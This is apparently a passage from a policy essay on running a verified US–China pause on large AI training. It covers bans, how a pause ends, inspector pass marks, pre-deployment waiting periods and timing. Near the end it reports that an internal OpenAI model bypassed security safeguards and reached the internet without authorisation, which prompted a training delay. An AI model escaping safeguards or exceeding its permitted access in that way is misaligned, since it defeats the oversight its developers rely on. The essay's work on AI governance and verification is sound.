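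This plan assumes that China and the United States admit each other's inspectors. If they refuse, both could follow the plan at home and exchange the results. That would train two inspectorates, but neither government would learn much about whether the other had complied.

### What stops

The plan bans all large training runs, including post-training, because a ban is easier to check than a limit on their size. A restriction on public releases alone would be even easier to check, but *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying releases unless development and internal use also stop.

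Another option is to stop making chips. According to openparliament.ca, one expert told Canadian MPs that this would be more robust than complicated technical verification, and that there was no time to look for a perfect solution. The expert would also stop building and maintaining chip factories. That suits a long halt better than a six-month pause, because neglected factories may not restart on schedule. During a short pause, factories could instead send new chips to sealed warehouses, although companies would receive six months' supply all at once when the pause ended.

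AI-run research is the hardest activity to include in a pause. A ban that inspectors cannot check would put honest companies at a disadvantage and teach the inspectors little. In a first pause, governments might only require companies to let embedded evaluators record how much AI-run research takes place. Governments could decide later whether to restrict it.

### How the pause ends

A pause can expire on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, or continue until they agree to end it. This choice affects how long the pause lasts, even if it does not change anyone's views. Suppose that at the end of each six-month term, each of two governments has an independent 50% chance of wanting to continue. If both must agree to renew the pause, it has a 25% chance of continuing at the end of each term and lasts an average of two months beyond the first term. If both must agree to end it, the chance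 is 75% and the average is 18 months.

Renewal by default would keep a government from ending the pause by stalling until the deadline, but it would also confirm companies' fear that a short pause is really a long one. A fixed end date is better for a first pause, perhaps with one extension of up to 60 days if both governments want to finish the tests.

A third possibility is to end the pause when its aims are met. The AI Futures Project treats a temporary pause as a stopgap until there are rules for resuming training. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will extend its current delay if its progress on protecting and aligning the next model is unsatisfactory in January. Such a condition gives companies a reason to do the work, but Anthropic will be judging its own progress. Rival governments would need to agree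 in advance on outside assessors and tests.

| Ability | Test | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Compare declarations with sales records | For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, fewer than 32,000 H100-equivalents unexplained |
| Gaining entry | The 40 trial visits | Full agreed access on at least 38 |
| Recognising a breach | Ten staged breaches | At least eight found |
| Responding | One staged breach, from discovery to shutdown order | No more than 20 days |

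The first pass mark is the number of chips that could complete a banned run in 90 days, on the earlier assumptions. Meeting the last pass mark would bring the whole response to 50 days if detection takes 30. That is two days shorter than the 52-day breakout time that remained after six months in the earlier example, where only algorithms improved.

Eight out of ten is a fairly demanding standard. Inspectors who recognise 90% of breaches would reach it about 93% of the time, while inspectors who recognise only half would reach it about 5% of the time. The parties would learn much less from a single staged breach, since the weaker inspectors would recognise it half the time.

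The exercise cannot show that false accusations are rare. Even if inspectors accuse none of the ten honest sites, their true false-accusation rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. The earlier example required a rate of about one in 2,300, and staged visits alone could not establish that in a six-month pause.

### Duties that continue

The ban and the emergency power to enforce it end when training resumes. Owners should still have to update the registry and give notice before they move large numbers of chips. Inspectors should keep their cameras and meters at the biggest sites and visit a few times a year to check them. Protection for whistleblowers should also continue, because an employee may not feel safe reporting a breach until long after the pause.

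A useful new rule would require companies to notify inspectors before each large training run. The inspectors could then compare meter readings with runs they knew were taking place and improve their methods for the next pause. Companies would want to keep their plans from competitors, so the notice could give only the site, the start date and a rough amount of compute.

Read-only access to code and staff messages is harder to justify once the ban ends, and rival governments would probably insist that this access stop. Domestic evaluators could keep their access under a separate agreement, as METR already does at Anthropic.

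### Waiting periods as repeated short stops

A compulsory wait before companies use each new model internally would let inspectors practise several times, rather than once as in a single pause. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 11 November 2026) proposes a wait that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, during which a company could use the model only for safety testing. The wait might need to lengthen because some problems in more capable models, such as those that arise on very long tasks or among large groups of AI agents, are harder to find quickly.

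Under this proposal, the waiting period begins when the company sends an auditor a hash of the model's weights, which prevents it from swapping in a different version later. The rule covers a family of models as soon as one version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The proposal exempts models below a minimum capability level, so that harmless ones don't have to wait, and penalizes companies that wrongly claim an exemption.

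The auditor could also release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency, for instance when another model is already causing damage. A general pause would need a similar exception, since a dangerous flaw in a widely used model might need repair in less than six months.

Companies could keep training during the wait, so the waits would give auditors no practice at confirming that training has stopped. annawang fears that stopping training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let better algorithms accumulate unused.

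Ten days is a short time for safety testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most serious risks. That is four weeks, about as long as METR had with GPT-5 before its release. Anthropic's 14-day wait is half as long. Amodei recommends a longer wait than Anthropic's, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to investor pressure, though he says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

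Longer waits would still not slow AI very much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate when AI would far surpass humans. A 14-day wait would delay that point by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These delays are less than half of what Häggström's simple multiplication gives, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

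The waits could lengthen in steps to build capacity, for instance from 10 days to 30 and then 60. Each step would depend on auditors showing that they had properly checked the previous wait. Companies would know in advance what would trigger a longer wait, and auditors would have managed a 10-day wait before they had to supervise a 90-day one.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton would replace the fixed wait with a rule that companies may use only publicly released models for internal research. Outsiders could easily see which models qualified, but a company in a hurry might release a model too early. Brinton accepts that the rule alone would not be enough to pace AI.

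### When to hold the pause

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens argues for an early pause partly because enforcement will get harder. If one person with a good AI model can do research that once took a team of specialists, inspectors will have to find projects that involve far fewer people and chips. Dickens also doubts that companies will judge the risks well at the last moment, when pausing would certainly lose them a lot of money and catastrophe would still be uncertain.

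The case for waiting is that people will support a pause more readily when the danger is plain. Dickens concedes a version of this, noting that AI is already unpopular and that widespread job losses could create enough political will to outweigh the money at stake. An earlier pause might use up support on a danger many people don't yet believe in.

In the simple model, the case for waiting depends on how much it raises *s*, how much it lowers *q*, and how likely a dangerous model is to arrive first. Suppose that waiting until the danger is clearer raises *s* after a kept pause from the main example's 0.25 to 0.40, but that faster AI and better-hidden research lower *q* from 0.50 to 0.30. The product is 0.12, almost the same as the 0.125 from an early pause. If there is also a 25% chance that a dangerous model arrives before the late pause can begin, the product falls to 0.09. Waiting would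 then be better only if it raised *s* above about 0.56.

Lead times are a reason to start preparing early, whichever side is right. If governments need six months to prepare, six for the pause and another six to correct the faults it reveals, they must begin 18 months before they might need a long halt. In September 2026, *AI breakout time* forecast that fully automated AI research was one or two years away. On that forecast, the latest safe date to start preparing falls between March 2026 and March 2027.

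Governments could prepare now and set the date of the pause later. They could also agree to start it earlier if a specific event occurred, such as a serious loss of control over a model. They would have to be ready before that event, because even if an accident made them willing to act, they would still need trained inspectors.

Companies also stop work for their own reasons. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. If inspectors had already agreed terms of entry and installed meters, they could have used that delay to test whether they could detect that training had stopped.
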